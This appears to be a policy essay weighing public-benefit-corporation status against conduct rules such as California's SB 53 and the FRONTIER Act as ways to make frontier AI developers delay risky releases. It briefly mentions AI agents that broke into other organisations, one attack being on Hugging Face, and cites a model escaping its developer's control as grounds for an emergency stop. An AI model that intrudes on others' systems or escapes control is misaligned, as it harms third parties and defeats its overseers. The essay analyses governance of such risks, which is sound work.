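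One disclosure does help estimate the cost of caution. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Its revenue in that period was about $33 billion, so these customers accounted for roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from them while it investigates, and it expects the proportion to fall as enforcement improves. If it cut them off much sooner than competitors cut off theirs, it would give up a measurable amount of revenue, although some of the violations may have little to do with safety.

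### Comparing outside safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's safety index allows a rough comparison by legal form. In the winter 2025 edition, the two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored highest, as supporters of the form would hope. Both received a C+, while Google DeepMind received a C and the other five companies received grades in the D range.

The ordinary companies' scores differ from one another much more than Google's differs from OpenAI's. Google scored well above Meta although neither is a PBC, so the form cannot explain that gap. Three of the remaining companies are Chinese and operate under different laws, and xAI had briefly been a benefit corporation.

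OpenAI's grade is also hard to use as evidence, because most of the conduct behind it came before the company became a PBC in October 2025. The institute records each company's legal structure as part of its assessment. If the graders gave Anthropic credit for being a PBC, its grade is not independent evidence that being a PBC makes a company safer.

### The case for the form

Defenders of the form can reply that release decisions are the wrong place to look for its effects, because it works slowly, by influencing who joins the company, who invests in it and what its directors discuss. On this view, it may change many small choices without leading the company to make any single large sacrifice.

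Recruitment is the most plausible example. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September of the same year with a warning about the dangers of AI. A company full of such people may find problems that another company would miss, and may find them harder to ignore. But the legal form was only part of what created that reputation. Coxon also said that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

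The form may also improve how boards make decisions. *A Strong First Step* (2026), an article on PBCs and governance reform, argues that boards that take their balancing duties seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, while other boards might consider only profit. This is surely true of such boards, but people dispute how many there are and whether they would have ignored those costs under an ordinary charter. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, with two members according to KSL, but any corporation can set one up.

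Advance warning to investors is probably the benefit that depends most on the PBC form. Chen and Mezzanotti describe PBC status as a way for founders and investors with similar aims to find each other. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares after reading that the mission might reduce profits has less reason to feel cheated when it does. A board that expects fewer angry shareholders may in turn feel freer to delay a release.

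That benefit could fade once shares trade publicly, because anyone can buy them, including people who want the board to ignore the mission. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, two law professors, ask whether a listed company can keep the benefits of the form, and what the statute adds now that shareholders can drop the form more easily. Anthropic's listing is too recent to settle either question. Sarah Kreps expects competition to make the mission harder to keep. She told the Associated Press that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much more careful about dangerous questions, and wondered whether the companies would rethink those limits as they lose customers to Chinese open-source models that answer anything.

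### Other explanations for what the companies did

Even if PBCs are more careful, the form might not be the cause. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company around safety, and they might have delayed the same training run at an ordinary corporation. Ordinary investors also had too little power over the board to make the founders hurry. Zuckerberg has similar freedom at Meta because of his voting shares. Founder control may explain more of these delays than the balancing duty does.

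The pauses at both PBCs also followed embarrassing incidents. Any company whose agents had broken into other organisations would want to stop and find out why, if only because it could be sued. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products. A regulator would have difficulty telling whether the companies paused to protect the public or because they were worried about regulators.

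The companies' businesses also differ. Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, whereas Google and Meta can fall back on advertising. A three-month delay would therefore hurt Anthropic more, which makes any delay there more impressive. But a serious accident would also hurt it more, so its shareholders have a stronger financial reason to be careful. Only two of the leading developers are PBCs, so there is no good way to separate these influences statistically.

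### Why results from volunteers may not carry over

Self-selection could produce a large difference between PBCs and ordinary companies even if the legal form had no effect. Suppose cautious boards delay a release after 70% of serious warnings and other boards do so after 20%, whatever their charters say. If 80% of companies that choose the form have cautious boards, compared with 30% of companies that don't, PBCs would delay a release after an average of 60% of serious warnings and ordinary companies after 35%.

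PBCs would then wait after 60% of warnings and ordinary companies after 35%. If a legislature forced the ordinary companies to convert, they would still wait after 35% of warnings, because they would have the same boards. A researcher who concluded that the form makes companies 25 percentage points more likely to wait would be wrong.

Some of the form's real benefits might also shrink if it were mandatory. An engineer who wants to work for a careful company can learn something from Anthropic's choice to be a PBC. If Meta and SpaceX had to be PBCs too, the label would no longer distinguish one employer from another. Investors would also lose this way of telling companies apart. Venture funds that backed PBCs mostly seem to have done so because they liked the mission, while Alphabet's shareholders would already own the company when its directors took on the new duty.

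The closest research on a mandate is discouraging, although it concerns a different law. Chen and Mezzanotti cite a 2025 study by Bennett, Stulz and Wang of a change that weakened shareholder primacy in Nevada. After the change, the affected listed companies had weaker governance and invested less. An AI developer that invested less might slow its development, which some people would welcome, or it might run fewer safety tests. Chen and Mezzanotti conclude only that governments should still offer alternatives to the ordinary corporation, because companies that choose them can benefit, but that combining profit with other goals may not suit the typical company.

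A supporter of a mandate could answer that it would remove a disadvantage that companies also face when they volunteer to be PBCs. A careful PBC now competes with companies that have no duty to balance the public's interests, and Anthropic dropped its pledge partly for that reason. If every American developer had that duty, each might worry less about being the only one to delay a release. But Delaware's version of the duty lets all of them release early, so no board could count on its rivals being careful.

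### A test that disclosure would allow

Before requiring the form, a legislature could collect evidence by making every frontier developer, whatever its legal form, file a short confidential report on each major release. The report would give the date the company's testers wanted to release the model, the actual release date, any unresolved warnings, the board's estimate of what waiting would cost, and the board's reasons for its decision. Directors would also have to state whether any public-benefit duty had affected their votes. The testers should send their part directly to the regulator so that managers could not persuade them to ask for a shorter delay.

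To judge safety spending, the regulator could ask for a few narrow figures, such as the computing hours used to test for dangerous capabilities before release and the number of staff who can run those tests without a product manager's permission. These would be harder to inflate than a single total for safety spending.

If the legislature later required the form, the regulator could compare the companies that had to change their legal form with those that did not. Suppose that before the mandate, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX agreed to 40% of the delays their testers requested, and that afterwards they agreed to 60%, a rise of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that Anthropic and OpenAI, whose legal form had not changed, went from 50% to 65% over the same period because of new regulations and a frightening accident. Their 15-point rise is a rough measure of what would have happened without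 the mandate, which leaves about 5 points that the mandate might explain.

The regulator would need many years of data to detect an effect that small. To have a good chance of telling a 60% rate from a 50% rate, a researcher needs roughly 390 decisions from each group of companies. If two PBCs made ten major release decisions a year between them, that would take about 39 years. Telling 80% from 50% would take only about 39 decisions from each group, or four years, and somewhat longer in practice because decisions by the same board resemble one another. The regulator could therefore learn from the reports within a few years whether the form has a large effect on releases. To find a smaller effect, it would have to read the directors' reasons and look for cases where the duty changed a director's vote.

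## Choosing between a corporate-form mandate and rules on conduct

Supporters of a universal mandate expect that a company would no longer lose business by waiting for more testing when its rival does not. A hypothetical game can test this, in which two companies each have a finished model and must decide whether to release it early or wait. The table shows one company's profit, and the same figures apply to its rival.

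| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company waits | 5 | 1 |
| Company releases early | 8 | 3 |

Releasing early earns a company 3 units more than waiting if its rival waits, and 2 more if its rival releases early, so a board that cares only about profit will release early whatever it expects its rival to do. If both boards reason this way, each company earns 3 units instead of the 5 it would earn if both waited. Each early release also does 6 units of harm to the public, for a total of 12.

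### A fine and a balancing duty in the same game

Suppose a law fines a company 4 for releasing early. If its rival waits, the company now earns 4 by releasing early and 5 by waiting. If its rival releases early, the company loses 1 by doing the same and earns 1 by waiting. Waiting is therefore better whatever the rival does. Any fine above 3 has this effect if the company is certain to pay it, but if the regulator catches only half of early releases, the fine must exceed 6.

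If both companies wait, neither pays the fine and each earns 2 more than it did without the law. A developer can therefore want a rule that restrains it, so long as the rule restrains its rivals too. (It may also like the idea that newcomers will struggle to afford compliance.)

Under a balancing duty, directors decide how much weight, *w*, to give public harm compared with an equal amount of profit. An early release then counts as a loss of 6*w*. If the rival waits, the board gives up 3 in profit by waiting too, so it will wait only if *w* is above one half. If the rival releases, the board gives up only 2 by waiting, so a weight above one third is enough. The duty therefore makes waiting the best choice in both cases only if *w* is above one half. Delaware's statute does not fix *w*, and its safe harbor would protect an informed and disinterested board that used a weight of one tenth.

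Now suppose a careful board uses a weight of 0.6 and its newly converted rival uses 0.1. The careful company waits and earns 1, while its rival releases early and earns 8. Each would earn the same amount if only the careful company were a PBC. The mandate removes the penalty for restraint only if it raises the rival's weight above one half, and there is no good evidence yet that PBC status does this.

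A mandate might do better if a second release adds little harm, because it could help rival boards trust each other to wait. A board could argue that its restraint is pointless when a rival is about to release a similar model anyway, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly for a reason like this. Suppose the second release adds only 1 of harm. A board that gives harm a weight of 0.6 will wait if it expects its rival to wait, because releasing would gain 3 of profit but cause harm that it counts as 3.6. If it expects its rival to release, it will release too, because it would gain 2 of profit and count the extra harm as only 0.6. Two such boards would both wait if they trusted each other. Making both companies PBCs might help a little, but a board with a weight of 0.1 can have the same charter, so neither company could tell from the charter how much weight its rival gives to harm.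 A fine of 4 would exceed the profit from releasing in either case, so both boards would wait without needing to trust each other.

Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, have suggested another source of trust. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, they ask the leading companies to agree to pace development and let outsiders verify it. Each company would learn far more about its rival from verification than from a charter. But in the original game, a company still gains 3 by breaking the agreement while its rival keeps it, so the agreement would also need a penalty. Foreign competitors would have to join too, because American fines and directors' duties would not restrain them.

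### Laws that hold developers to their own plans

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to *United States*, a summary of the new requirements by the lawyer Tam. A framework must explain how the company uses its risk assessments to decide whether to release a model. The company must follow the framework, but it writes the framework itself.

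SB 53 can affect a release if the developer's framework contains a precise promise. A developer that promised to wait for an outside evaluator's approval would break the law by releasing a model without it, but one that promised only to "consider" the evaluator's findings could release the same model legally. A developer can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

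New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. An auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules, but the audit requirement alone does not make the company delay a launch. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

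The penalties are also small compared with what a company can earn by releasing early. In the earlier hypothetical, launching three months early was worth $1.2 billion. If that amount corresponds to the gain of 3 from releasing alone, the fine of 4 would be $1.6 billion, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Bad publicity and lawsuits might deter a company more than the fine would.

### The power to stop a release

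The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further by requiring the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for each model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

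That is a balancing test, but it differs usefully from the PBC's because someone other than the directors applies it, and the developer's profit is not a separate interest to weigh against public safety. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill's reliance on licensed verifiers because it avoids writing technical standards into law. OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

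However, the test compares a model's benefits with its risks without considering whether waiting would be better. The hypothetical board's model had an expected harm of $2.5 billion if released at once. If it offered $20 billion of benefits, it could pass, even though three more months of work would prevent $2 billion of the harm at a cost of $1.2 billion. A drafter could fix this by requiring the verifier to compare immediate release with any reasonable delay that the company's testers had requested.

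The FRONTIER Act would affect release decisions most directly through emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

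The bill leaves unclear how serious a warning would have to be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that definition covers a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe itself is not close, so the hypothetical model's 5% chance of a $50 billion accident might qualify on the day of release. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, evidently reads the power more narrowly, because it wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

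The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. One violation lasting 90 days would cost at most $900 million, less than the $1.2 billion the hypothetical company would gain by launching early. But wilful violations would also be crimes, which executives would probably take more seriously than the fine.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give the government a narrower power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger justifying such a step would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to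 CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Requiring a judge's approval might delay action by days in an emergency. It would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked, a risk that Anthropic has reason to consider after its dispute with the Pentagon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration also forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. There is no public evidence that a balancing duty has ever kept a model out of use, as the June suspension did, whatever its merits.

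### Requiring a share of research

Among the rules compared here, only state senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would set a minimum for safety work. Major developers would have to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the amount publicly and accept independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*.

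The effect of a 5% minimum for safety spending would depend on what counts as safety. The developer described earlier spends 2% of its $10 billion research budget on safety by a narrow definition and 10% by a broad one. It would have to spend another $300 million under the narrow definition and nothing more under the broad one. Even under the narrow definition, the minimum would not affect the release decision, because the company could pay for better tests and still launch over the testers' objections.

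| Rule | Does it reach a release decision? | Does it reach a safety budget? | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware's balancing duty | Directors must consider the public, but may release or wait | No | In force for companies that choose the form | Delaware Code |
| California's SB 53 | Only through the developer's own promises | No | In force | Tam |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only through the developer's own promises | No | Takes effect in January 2027 | Tam |
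| Illinois's SB 315 audits | Not directly; auditors check compliance | No, beyond the cost of audits | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Tam |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by emergency order | No, beyond the cost of verification | Introduced in July 2026; not passed; under revision | Rep. Lori Trahan's office |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, by a judge's order | No, beyond the cost of evaluation | Private draft | Baker Botts |
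| Becker's safety-research share | No | Yes | Proposed, not law | KALW |

California may eventually adopt stronger rules. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set safety standards, require independent testing and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These rules would cover decisions to release models, but the legislature would have to act on the recommendations first.

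The federal position is also unsettled. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and could face President Trump's veto. A federal mandate on corporate form would face the same obstacles.

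### The objection that stakeholder duties protect managers

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two corporate law scholars, have a more basic objection to such mandates. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they argue that letting directors weigh the interests of stakeholders (employees, customers and others whom a company affects) does stakeholders little good. Directors' pay and positions still depend mostly on shareholders, so they have little reason to sacrifice profit. But managers can excuse poor results to shareholders by saying that they were serving stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita also fear that people who expect companies to behave responsibly will put less pressure on governments to pass laws requiring it.

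They tested part of this with Kobi Kastiel in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), which examined more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider stakeholders. They found that corporate leaders negotiated gains for shareholders and often for themselves, but very little protection for employees or other stakeholders.

A defender of the PBC could point out that those laws only permitted directors to consider other interests, whereas a PBC's directors must balance them. But Delaware's safe harbor narrows this difference. The companies in the study also resemble those a mandate would newly cover, because neither group chose a public mission. Still, the study is less informative about whether a company's leaders would release a dangerous model, because selling a company is rare and its leaders may be about to leave when they do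 it.

The worry that public benefit status would insulate managers from shareholders applies more to some developers than to others. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's voting shares already protect managers from unhappy shareholders. At Microsoft, ordinary shareholders can replace the board, so a new excuse for poor performance might protect managers more. After a conversion, shareholders could still vote the directors out, but they would find it harder to win a lawsuit over a sale of the company at a low price.

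The prediction about regulation has not come true for AI so far. The two largest specialist developers are PBCs, and both have asked for federal rules. Lau and colleagues also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But both companies adopted the form voluntarily, and a mandate could still reduce the pressure for regulation. Legislators who had just made every developer a PBC could claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies could cite the new duty as a reason to leave release decisions to their boards.

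Leo Strine, Delaware's chief justice until 2019 and a supporter of the PBC form, thinks stakeholder duties should accompany regulation. In *Restoration* (2021), he defends changes to corporate governance as part of a wider programme that includes stronger government protections. Companies help to shape the laws that govern them, so executives under pressure to maximise profit have a reason to lobby for weaker ones. On this view, changing whose interests directors must serve could make good regulation easier to pass.

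This reply is persuasive about what the two kinds of law could do together, but it assumes that the duty would change directors' behaviour. A PBC's board can still authorise lobbying against a safety bill, record as its reason that the bill would slow medical research, and rely on the safe harbor. A mandate could make such lobbying harder to hide by requiring developers to publish their positions on safety legislation and explain how they serve the public benefit.

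### How a safety law gives directors something to monitor

The duty of oversight connects regulation to corporate law more firmly. It comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after the government investigated its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. William Allen, the judge who approved a settlement, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for informing them whether it is obeying the law.

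Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Exculpation does not cover either failure, and a shareholder needs no minimum stake to sue.

Courts enforce directors' duty to monitor more readily when the danger is a breach of law than a bad business decision. In 2009 Chandler, the judge in the craigslist case, rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. He held that the duty does not make directors liable for misjudging business risk. Without a safety law, an AI developer's directors could try to describe a tester's warning as one of the many business risks of launching a product.

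Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how a safety law can affect directors' duties. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had procedures for complying with food safety rules, but the complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no process for hearing about serious problems. Strine let the suit proceed because food safety was so central to an ice cream company that its directors could not leave it entirely to managers.

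A court could reason similarly about SB 53. Suppose Alphabet promised in its framework to run an independent test before every major release, managers skipped the tests for a year, and the board had no way of finding out. The directors could be liable even though Alphabet is an ordinary corporation and they owe no balancing duty. California would not have to change Alphabet's charter or Delaware's definition of directors' duties, because Delaware law already requires directors to monitor compliance. SpaceX's directors are subject to Texas law, which has far fewer decisions on the duty to monitor.

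Oversight claims are still very hard to win. Directors must make a good-faith effort, but it need not succeed. A board that received the test results, took legal advice and wrongly concluded that the release was lawful would probably not be liable. Any damages go to the company and depend on what the violation cost it. A $1 million penalty leaves little to recover, so heavier penalties in the safety law would also make the directors' duty more effective.

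In *Caremark and ESG, Perfect Together* (2021), Strine, Smith and Steel argue that a company that aims above the legal minimum is less likely to fall below it by accident. For example, a developer that finishes its safety tests a month before the legal deadline has time to repeat one that failed. This is a sensible argument for adopting higher standards, but an ordinary corporation can adopt them too.

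### A duty for what the rules leave out

The case for combining a corporate-form mandate with conduct rules begins with the precautions legislators can specify in advance, such as testing for known dangers, obtaining an outside finding before release and reporting serious incidents. A rule requiring these, with a large enough penalty, is better than a duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public's, because the board does not have to decide how much the public's interests matter.

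However, legislators cannot list every decision that could harm the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, damage is catastrophic only if it arises from a single incident. A model that helped criminals commit a thousand separate frauds, each costing $5 million, would do $5 billion of damage without any one fraud reaching the $1 billion threshold. A board might also cut its testers' computing budget while the company still runs every required test, or choose between a careful buyer and a careless one. A duty to protect the public could cover such decisions without a new statute for each.

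The directors' duty would need to be stronger than Delaware's. If the safe harbor still protected any informed and disinterested decision, adding the duty to conduct rules would do little beyond letting directors refuse a high takeover bid. A duty that forbade directors to knowingly expose the public to a substantial risk of catastrophe would do more. A legislature could impose that duty on Alphabet and Microsoft without the expense of converting them into PBCs.

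Conduct rules would also help shareholders and regulators enforce that duty. The MPower shareholders lost partly because they had no record of how the directors weighed the competing interests. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers publish redacted versions of their verifiers' reports. A shareholder could then show that the board knew about a particular danger before it acted, without waiting months for a court to order the company to open its files.

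Critics can fairly object that a general duty would leave developers less sure that following clear rules is enough. A developer might pass every required test and still be sued over the release, and its directors might delay useful models to protect themselves. Limiting the duty to catastrophic risks and letting the regulator sue first would reduce this problem. The statute should also state that following the specific rules does not automatically satisfy the duty, and that the duty never excuses breaking a rule. Otherwise, a company could treat passing a narrow test as proof that it had met the whole duty, or skip the test because an early release would help patients.

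The federal legislation under negotiation could limit a state's power to add such a duty. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A change to directors' duties would probably still be allowed, but a requirement to publish unresolved warnings before each release might not be. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's November outline would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Under that outline, someone would have to decide whether a broad duty on directors protects the public more than a federal audit does.

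Bebchuk and Tallarita's warning about regulation also makes timing important. If a legislature passed the public benefit duty alone, it might never return to write the rules on conduct, and the companies would have a new argument against those rules. It could instead put both in the same bill, set a deadline for the regulator to issue the first safety standards, and require outside approval of major releases until the standards were issued.
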